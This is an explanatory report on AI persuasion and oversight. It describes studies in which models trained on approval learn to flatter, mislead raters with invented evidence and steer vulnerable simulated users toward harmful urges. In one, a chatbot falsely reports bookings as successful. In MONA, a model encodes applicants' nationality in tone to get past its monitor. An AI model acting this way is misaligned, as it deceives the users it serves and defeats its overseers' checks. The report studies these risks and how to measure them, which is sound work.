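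Shopping may be different, because people who ask a chatbot what to buy are inviting it to influence them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which one in five products was sponsored. When a model openly promoted the sponsored products, about 61% of people chose one. A model instructed to hide its intent was less persuasive here too, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored product, about twice the 20% expected from random choice.

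Some false beliefs may also be easier to change than views on economic policy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models instructed to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it. People also trusted AI more after these conversations than after ones in which the model debunked the theory. But the researchers assigned everyone to have the discussion, so the experiment doesn't show how often a chatbot would have the chance to persuade people this way in daily life.

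A more capable model might find more opportunities to persuade users, for example by connecting a question about shoe prices to trade policy. But such connections could make its focus on trade policy obvious.

An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could hide large effects on a few people. The average would be the same if 3.4% of users had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved. If those users were lonely, or relied on the chatbot for most of their news, the effect would be worrying even though the average is small.

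Small shifts can also matter when millions of people use the same chatbot. As with the slanted writing assistant in Pennsylvania, a shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close vote.

Open persuasion looks much less impressive when we count the people who never engage with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives the example of a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbot texted voters. Only 1.7% of them replied. If every person who replied had moved as far as Kalla's participants did in the open conversation, the average gain among all the voters contacted would have been

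0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points.

That is about a third of the covert chatbot's effect across its whole group. But a campaign can text almost anyone, while a covert persuader needs control of a chatbot that people already use.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Chatbots would then be cheaper, but not by enough to transform elections.

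Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion isn't working outside experiments. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls that miss by four points are also too inaccurate to detect an influence of one point.

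### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts looked like those of ordinary users. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites the danger that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

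The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after they had finished posting. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts but let the moderators release the comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the tactics in 1,532 of these comments:

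| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Agreed with or conceded something | 72.6% |
| Claimed personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Used a vivid case to suggest that something is common | 43.8% |
| Claimed an identity, such as lawyer or trauma survivor | 42.9% |

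Some of these figures may be too high. One of the published examples counts a general remark about teenagers as a reference to the other person's identity. Two human raters agreed with about 95% of the labels for mental shortcuts, such as judging from vivid cases, but Jaidka and Ahmed had already used the same 400 examples to improve the model's instructions. They also compared the comments with earlier studies of human writers on the forum, who cited authority much less often. Those people wrote in other threads, so different topics could explain part of the gap.

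The comments are clear evidence of deception. A language model has never worked in a hospital or survived an assault, so any comment it writes claiming to have done so is false. But readers can recognise the lie only if they know an AI wrote the comment, since a real nurse could have posted the same words.

The table doesn't show which tactics changed readers' minds. The researchers' software wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post, and an LLM judge selected the one to publish. A tactic might therefore be common because the judge tended to select replies that used it, even if it had no effect on readers.

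Users of the forum award a mark called a delta to comments that have changed their view. Publicly reported totals for the AI accounts ranged from 6 to 12 deltas each. Deltas are better evidence of influence than the accounts' tactics because they come from readers. However, someone who awarded a delta to an AI comment might have been persuaded anyway by a human reply an hour later, and people who read without commenting left no record of whether their views changed.

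Matching the deltas to the tactics wouldn't show which tactics worked, because a model might tell personal stories mainly to people who already sound open to persuasion. The released data also don't identify which comments the software tailored to a user's inferred age, sex or politics, so nobody can use them to test whether tailoring helped.

### Labelling the AI and revealing its instructions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion, and whether revealing the chatbot's aim protects them better.

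They asked 1,500 British adults to discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The researchers had chosen policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive before, and told participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, and to keep quiet about its goal. It worked identically in all three groups and had no information about which notice a participant had seen:

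| What participants saw | People | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 |
| A card and a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same card, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions, and a banner saying that it was instructed to change their opinion | 497 | 6.3 |

The plain AI label made practically no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance what would count as a negligible effect, and their results ruled out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it correctly.

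Revealing the aim and instructions reduced the shift by nearly 7 points compared with either of the other groups. Participants who saw this information also silently argued more with the chatbot and found it more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign more harshly, which gives campaigners a reason to avoid such notices.

Each shift is the change in participants' opinions from before the conversation to after it. No comparison group talked about something else, so part of each shift might have happened anyway. This doesn't affect the 7-point difference between the notices, but "half" only approximately describes the reduction. Some participants who read that the chatbot would try to change their opinion may also have reported less change to avoid seeming easily led.

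### A general warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. The warning didn't reveal what a particular chatbot was trying to do.

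In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a model that used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined their opinions with their choice of which charity should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the model's position by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

The second experiment involved 1,216 people and fifteen political questions. Some participants saw the general warning, and others also learned which side the model would argue for. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Each estimate had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance, and the specific warning could still be somewhat better or worse than the general one.

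Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimated that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. However, the average reduction was about 2 points, which is closer to a quarter of the 8.4-point change among people who saw no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the exact proportion is uncertain. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

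These results make it harder to explain why warnings about biased writing assistants failed, since the warning that worked here was also general. The type of activity may matter more than how specific the warning is. A chatbot's argument appears in its own message, which the user can stop and check for flaws, whereas a writing assistant's suggestion appears in the middle of the user's own sentence, and the user may then build on it with their own arguments.

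### Why knowing the aim can help more than knowing the source

Most chatbot users didn't need the label to know they were talking to an AI. In all three of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one.

Knowing a chatbot's aim changes how much weight a user should give its arguments. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and ten against it. If a neutral adviser gives eight arguments in favour and none against, a listener can reasonably conclude that the case is one-sided. Eight arguments from an advocate are much weaker evidence of that, because an advocate could have found eight for either position. A user who knows that the chatbot is an advocate can learn from its facts and still allow for what it has left out. If such users are persuaded less,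 part of the reason may therefore be sensible reasoning rather than stubbornness.

Knowing that the source is an AI may even make people less critical. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something whose position they believed was fixed. However, earlier research cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people were persuaded to a similar degree whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI.

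A label could be more useful on a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where readers don't already know that an AI is writing. With a label, they would at least know not to believe a comment that opens by claiming twenty years of nursing experience.

Knowing that a chatbot is promoting a product doesn't always protect people from its influence. In the shopping experiments, adding a "Sponsored" label and telling people that the chatbot would promote some products lowered the share who chose a promoted product only from about 61% to 55.5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reports that a chatbot influenced purchases even among people who correctly guessed which product it favoured. They guessed only when the researchers asked, so some may not have suspected anything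 while they were choosing. A shopper may also knowingly accept a promoted product because it seems good enough and saves further searching.

Warnings can also make accurate information less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversation less persuasive. A politician who wanted supporters to keep a false belief could use such a warning, whether or not it was true.

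All these warnings came just before a conversation in which the chatbot was certain to argue for something. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a warning on the first day would have had to keep people alert through weeks of ordinary questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of a notice to fade as people get used to it. They also note that a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on what its operator reports, so they want such notices to be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the chatbot's written instructions, but this would miss an undocumented tendency that the model had acquired in training.

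## Training and testing on the approval of the people being influenced

A model can acquire an undocumented tendency to steer people even if nobody at the company wants it to. This can happen when developers train it on the approval of the people it talks to. If users click the thumbs-up more often after flattery, training makes flattery more common, even though no written instruction mentions it.

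Approval is worth collecting, because users know what they wanted and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the reply has just influenced the person who rates it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly convinces a tenant that the landlord can't raise the rent. The tenant is relieved and rates the answer highly. A more convincing argument for the same false claim would have earned an even higher rating, because the tenant judges the answer using the belief it produced.

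### How training turns approval into behaviour

The best-known method of training on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe its steps:

1. People evaluate a collection of replies, for example by choosing the better of two answers to the same question.
2. Developers train another model, the *reward model*, to imitate these evaluations, because asking a person about every reply would cost too much.
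3. The language model writes new replies and the reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, and repeats the process many times.

Training on approval uses a model of human responses to search for outputs, as did the programs that computed adversarial images and reward schedules. Developers may want correct answers, but the training favors high-scoring ones, and the scores reflect any mistakes that raters regularly make.

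Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. In a common kind of reward model, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose people choose a flattering version of an answer over a plain one 55 times in 100, a preference most of them would hardly notice. The reward model then learns to score the flattering version higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. If the strength of this penalty is *β*, ideal training multiplies the odds of the flattering version by e^(0.2/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, that is e², or about 7.4, so a model that used to flatter half the time would do so 88% of the time.

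Training can also teach a model to make errors that raters don't see. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 50 right, makes 30 obvious mistakes and makes 20 that a hurried rater misses, so the rater approves 70 answers. Training on these approvals discourages the obvious mistakes but rewards correct answers and hidden mistakes equally. If hiding a mistake is easier to learn than avoiding it, the model could end up with 50 correct answers and 50 hidden mistakes. The rater would approve all 100 and conclude that the model had greatly improved.

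### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real raters. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. Both tasks had a reliable answer key, so the researchers could compare what raters approved with what was correct.

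Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
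|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness hardly changed. With the first reward, the raters did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

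The raters made an effort. The readers used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs. But reading a whole passage at a normal pace would take about a quarter of an hour, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument. After training, these arguments were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as invented statistics. The faulty programs became harder to read, which led raters towards quick tests, and the programs often passed every test that the rater wrote.

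When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause rather than reinforcement learning itself. The programming result needs more caution because the researchers built that reward themselves. They had noticed that raters wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The experiment shows what a model does when its reward misses the same errors that people miss, but a reward model trained on people's ratings might have missed different errors.

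These error rates come from small models that are long out of date, so we can't use them to estimate how often a current model misleads its raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

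The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's sets of test questions, but none of the tests in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that people liked the new version. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some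 were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and the signs that users liked the model, and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

An A/B test has a control group, so this one may have measured the update's effect on approval quite accurately. The mistake was to treat approval, a misleading measure, as the outcome that mattered. Adding a million users to the trial would not have fixed this, because it would only have made the estimate of approval more precise.

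OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' clicks had probably contributed to the problem, but users also seem to have helped expose it, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching.

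In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

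The episode is good evidence that a company can test a flattering model on its users and read the result as an improvement. It doesn't show how much harm the flattery did, because neither account includes measurements of how the update affected users' beliefs or decisions.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

The GPT-4o update was easy to notice because the model flattered so many people. A model that behaved badly with only a few users would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce such a model. In the study, language models played the users and gave the ratings.

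In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges to do things such as take drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up for sound advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to act on these urges. The background descriptions of this 2% suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist. After several rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged these users and still gave the others sound advice, since that combination earned the most approval. The exact wording of the descriptions didn't matter, and the targeting also appeared when they didn't mention gullibility.

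A reviewer who read 100 of these conversations, chosen at random, would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training, presumably because the test questions contained none of the signs that triggered its bad advice.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

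No real people took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training does if such users exist, but they don't measure how common those users are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, and plausibly one person in fifty sometimes rewards a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear.

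### Flattery and false theories that people rate highly

Experiments with real people support that belief. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

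The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being one of the posters and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table gives the estimated difference that flattery made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

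| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. People felt just as much in the right whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, and whether they were told it came from a person or an AI. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. One possible reason for its influence is that it mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

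No group in the comparison received a neutral reply, which is a weakness. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so the critical chatbot may have made some people feel guiltier than they should have. A neutral group would have been hard to create, because people often read neutral replies as approval.

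The higher ratings are open to the same doubt, since people may have disliked being scolded rather than liked being flattered. Training on ratings would favour the flattering reply in either case.

People can also give better ratings to a model that misinforms them. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment on conspiracy theories, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. A fact-checking program classified 26.5% of the model's checkable claims as false when it promoted a theory, compared with 11.8% when it debunked one.

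Participants nevertheless rated the promoting model higher than the debunking model for new information (6.2 versus 5.1 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI rose only slightly more after promotion (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than after debunking (0.37). People had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to contradict them while the promoting model could agree.

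A second experiment, using the ordinary GPT-4o, gave similar ratings. However, in a combined analysis of all four experiments, people rated the debunking model slightly better and trusted it slightly more. The preference for the misleading model may therefore not hold generally, and it is safer to conclude that ratings did not reliably identify it as misleading.

### Ratings of real conversations

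In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns outside experiments, in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. So that no researcher had to read private chats, a Claude model classified the transcripts for signs that a conversation could *disempower* a user, meaning that it could lead them to false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that went against their values.

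Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, the model confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software. Anthropic says AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

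Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-ups was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of each kind, and for those in which users showed that they had actually adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that the model had written. Many of these users had returned to the same conversation to express regret, and people in the transcripts repeatedly said of such messages that "it wasn't me".

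The most likely explanation is that people rate a conversation lower once they realise it has harmed them, and people who still believe a false story haven't realised this. But these findings are correlations. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may be more likely to click the thumbs-up whatever it writes, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier also had only the transcript, so it could miss harm that users never mentioned.

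Modern training doesn't rely on raw clicks alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial requests that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which the reward model scored highest. Selecting for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is better than one would expect from the clicks, but training with such a reward model wouldn't remove the behaviour either.

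### Delay, expert review and assisted evaluation

Developers can reply that these are problems with hasty ratings by ordinary users, and that better ratings are possible. One proposal is to ask people for ratings later, when they have seen the consequences. A traveller with an imaginary booking would change their rating at the airport. The regretted messages in the Claude data also suggest that people can correct a rating in hindsight, although Sharma and colleagues didn't compare early and late ratings by the same person.

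Asking for people's approval later helps only if something has revealed the mistake by then. One of Costello's participants was 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after another conversation corrected the false claims. The participant might well have given a different rating at the end than in the middle, but because of the correction, not the delay. Someone who drops a friend on a flattering chatbot's advice may never hear the friend's side and could still be grateful a year later. The advice would then count as a success in terms of long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight heavily.

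Expert reviewers have the advantage that the model usually has no information about them. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can't adapt its tricks to a particular reviewer as it can to a user whose history is in the conversation. Reviewers also have no personal stake in hearing that the user behaved well. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that the A/B test had missed, but this is a single case, and their unease was too vague to stop the release.

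Skill alone isn't enough, since Wen's experienced programmers approved nearly half of the faulty programs the model wrote after training. Time seems to matter more. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key for the reading questions, which suggests that careful reviewers can settle such questions. Reviewing every reply this way would be far too expensive. For personal advice, reviewers would also have to rely on the user's account of events, no matter how much time they had.

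*Assisted evaluation* uses AI to help people judge a model's outputs, or to check their ratings. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often reduced bad behaviour, but the therapy chatbot could still learn it from borderline conversations that the filter left in. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and began talking users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This also avoided a thumbs-down, and GPT-4o-mini was less likely to flag it. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data barely improved the therapy chatbot's behaviour, but improved its scores on the standard tests.

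Other aids include models that criticise an answer, write extra tests for a program, or debate each other in front of a rater. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried these aids on errors that training had made misleading. They tested one detector, which looks for signs of faulty code in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

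The evidence for checking facts is stronger. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't argue for it and often argued against it. In the rest, it still made people more confident in mostly false theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A rater with a fact-checking assistant would have found few false statements to mark down.

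## What output monitoring can and cannot establish

Costello and colleagues' results suggest that an overseer who only checks facts can prevent much harmful influence. But the researchers knew how much influence remained only because they asked people about their beliefs before and after the conversations.

Overseers can combine several methods, which catch different mistakes:

| Method | Unnoticed feature | Unpredicted effect | Effect that survives knowledge | Wrongly assumed effect |
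|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Sometimes | Only if experts already know of it | No | No |
| LLM judge | Often, if someone tells it what to count | Only if experts already know of it | No | No |
| Model's written reasoning | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Asking users | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Randomised comparison | Finds the effect, but may not identify the feature | Yes | Yes, if some participants get a warning | Yes |
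| Long-term tracking | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only with a control group |

### Reading the outputs

Human reviewers and LLM judges can catch false statements, banned content and known manipulation tactics, such as invented deadlines. A developer can justify blocking these without running a trial on people.

Reviewers can also estimate an upper limit on how common a problem is. Suppose they read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no invented deadlines. If one conversation in 1,000 had an invented deadline, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. This works only for problems the reviewers would recognise. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 500,000 affected conversations a week on a service that handles 500 million a week.

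Records of outputs also show how many people received them. Suppose a slanted answer about pensions moves readers by 2 points in a trial, and a company's logs show that 3% of its users get such an answer. If users respond as the participants did, the average shift across all users is 0.06 points. The company needs both the trial and the logs to calculate this.

An LLM judge can read far more than people can, but a model may influence its reader through something the judge doesn't count. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide on imaginary loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A second model read the rewritten text and penalised any direct or indirect reference to nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always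 predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made better decisions than it could have made without using the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low compared with her income, but warned that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had hardly any money to spare.

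The monitor had access to every word the model wrote. The researchers confirmed that nationality was affecting the decisions by changing only the nationality on the applications and comparing the results. The reader was the model itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the same tone would sway a human loan officer. It is also unclear whether the penalty taught the model to hide nationality, because the model still encoded it in its tone when the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead.

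### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends further research into monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed. Such monitoring could help detect covert persuasion. A model secretly promoting facial recognition might write in its chain of thought, "the user is undecided, so I'll leave out the wrongful arrests". An overseer who read this would know about an omission that is hard to spot in the reply.

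A model's written plan to persuade a user wouldn't show whether the user's opinion changed. If the covert chatbot in Kalla's eight-week experiment had written out its plan every time, the plan would have looked just as alarming whether the chatbot shifted users' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations or by ten times as much. If a model writes "this will make her anxious", that is only a guess, although researchers could use it to decide what to test.

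A model can also influence people without writing down any aim, for example if training on users' ratings has made it flatter them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Overseers could know both and still not know how the system affects its users.

Overseers may also be losing some of the access they now have. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening.

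### Asking users and following them over time

Users know things that transcripts don't contain. A tenant knows whether the landlord raised the rent, and a customer can report that they noticed a button was worded to make them feel guilty and gave in anyway. Developers can learn from such reports about effects that nobody predicted. The reports are much less useful for detecting influence that users didn't notice, and users may also attribute a change of mind to a chatbot when something else caused it.

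In long-term tracking, researchers follow the same people for months and record things like their opinions, debts or friendships. This can reveal dependence that builds up slowly, or show that an early effect has worn off. But without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of a change the AI system caused.

People who drop out can make the results still more misleading. Suppose 10,000 people start using an AI companion, with an average loneliness score of 50. After a year, the 6,000 remaining users average 46, which looks like an improvement of 4 points. But if the 4,000 who left averaged 57.5 at the start, the 6,000 who stayed must have averaged 45, so their loneliness rose by 1 point.

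A company could get a control group by releasing a feature to users at randomly assigned times. Users still waiting for it would show what happens without it. The company would also have to survey people who stopped using the service, because leaving them out would distort this comparison too.

### How many people a trial needs

Randomised comparison is the most direct way to measure an effect, but detecting a small one takes a great many people. Suppose researchers ask a yes-or-no question, and about half of the control group says yes. They accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The number of people needed in each group is about

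*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who say yes in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variation in people's answers, which makes an effect harder to see.

For an effect of 1 percentage point, from 50% to 51%, this gives

7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200 people per group.

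For an effect of 21 points, from 50% to 71%, it gives

7.84 × 0.4559 / 0.21² ≈ 81 people per group.

Kalla found shifts of very different sizes after covert and open persuasion. Detecting an effect about the size of the smaller shift takes nearly 500 times as many people as detecting one about the size of the larger, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more.

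Researchers can reduce the number by asking for people's opinions beforehand. Much of the variation in answers comes from what people already thought, and the earlier answers allow researchers to adjust for this. If *ρ* is the correlation between answers before and after, the number needed falls to roughly

*n* × (1 − *ρ*²).

With a correlation of 0.8, detecting the 1-point effect takes about 14,100 people per group instead of 39,200. With a correlation of 0.9, it takes about 7,400.

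The researchers should use the earlier answers to predict the later ones rather than subtract them. Subtraction multiplies the number of people needed by 2(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers, so it increases that number if *ρ* is below 0.5. At 0.3, the study would need about 54,900 people. Asking beforehand can also draw people's attention to the subject or make them stick to their first answer. The researchers who studied slanted autocomplete reduced this problem in their second experiment by collecting opinions weeks in advance.

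An effect on a small minority is harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 21 points and has no effect on the others. The average effect is then 0.42 points, which would take more than 220,000 people per group to detect. If researchers know how to recognise the vulnerable users, they need only about 81 of them in each group, whom they could find by screening about 8,100 people altogether. Researchers can therefore make a trial much cheaper by using interviews and complaints to help identify whom to study.

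Failing to find an effect doesn't prove a model is harmless. If a trial with 39,200 people in each group found no difference, the true effect could still be up to about 0.7 points in either direction. The model could also have affected something the trial didn't measure, such as whether people sign petitions.

### Cost, delay and consent

At £3 per participant, a trial with two groups of 39,200 people would cost about £235,000 to test one question about one version of a model. That would strain most academic budgets but not those of the largest developers. Developers also have plenty of potential participants, since 78,400 people would have been about one in 6,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

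Nobody can learn the effects of a year's use in less than a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Overseers can use short trials to decide whether to release a model and longer ones to decide whether to change or withdraw it. If the next model behaves differently, they will learn little about it from the longer trials.

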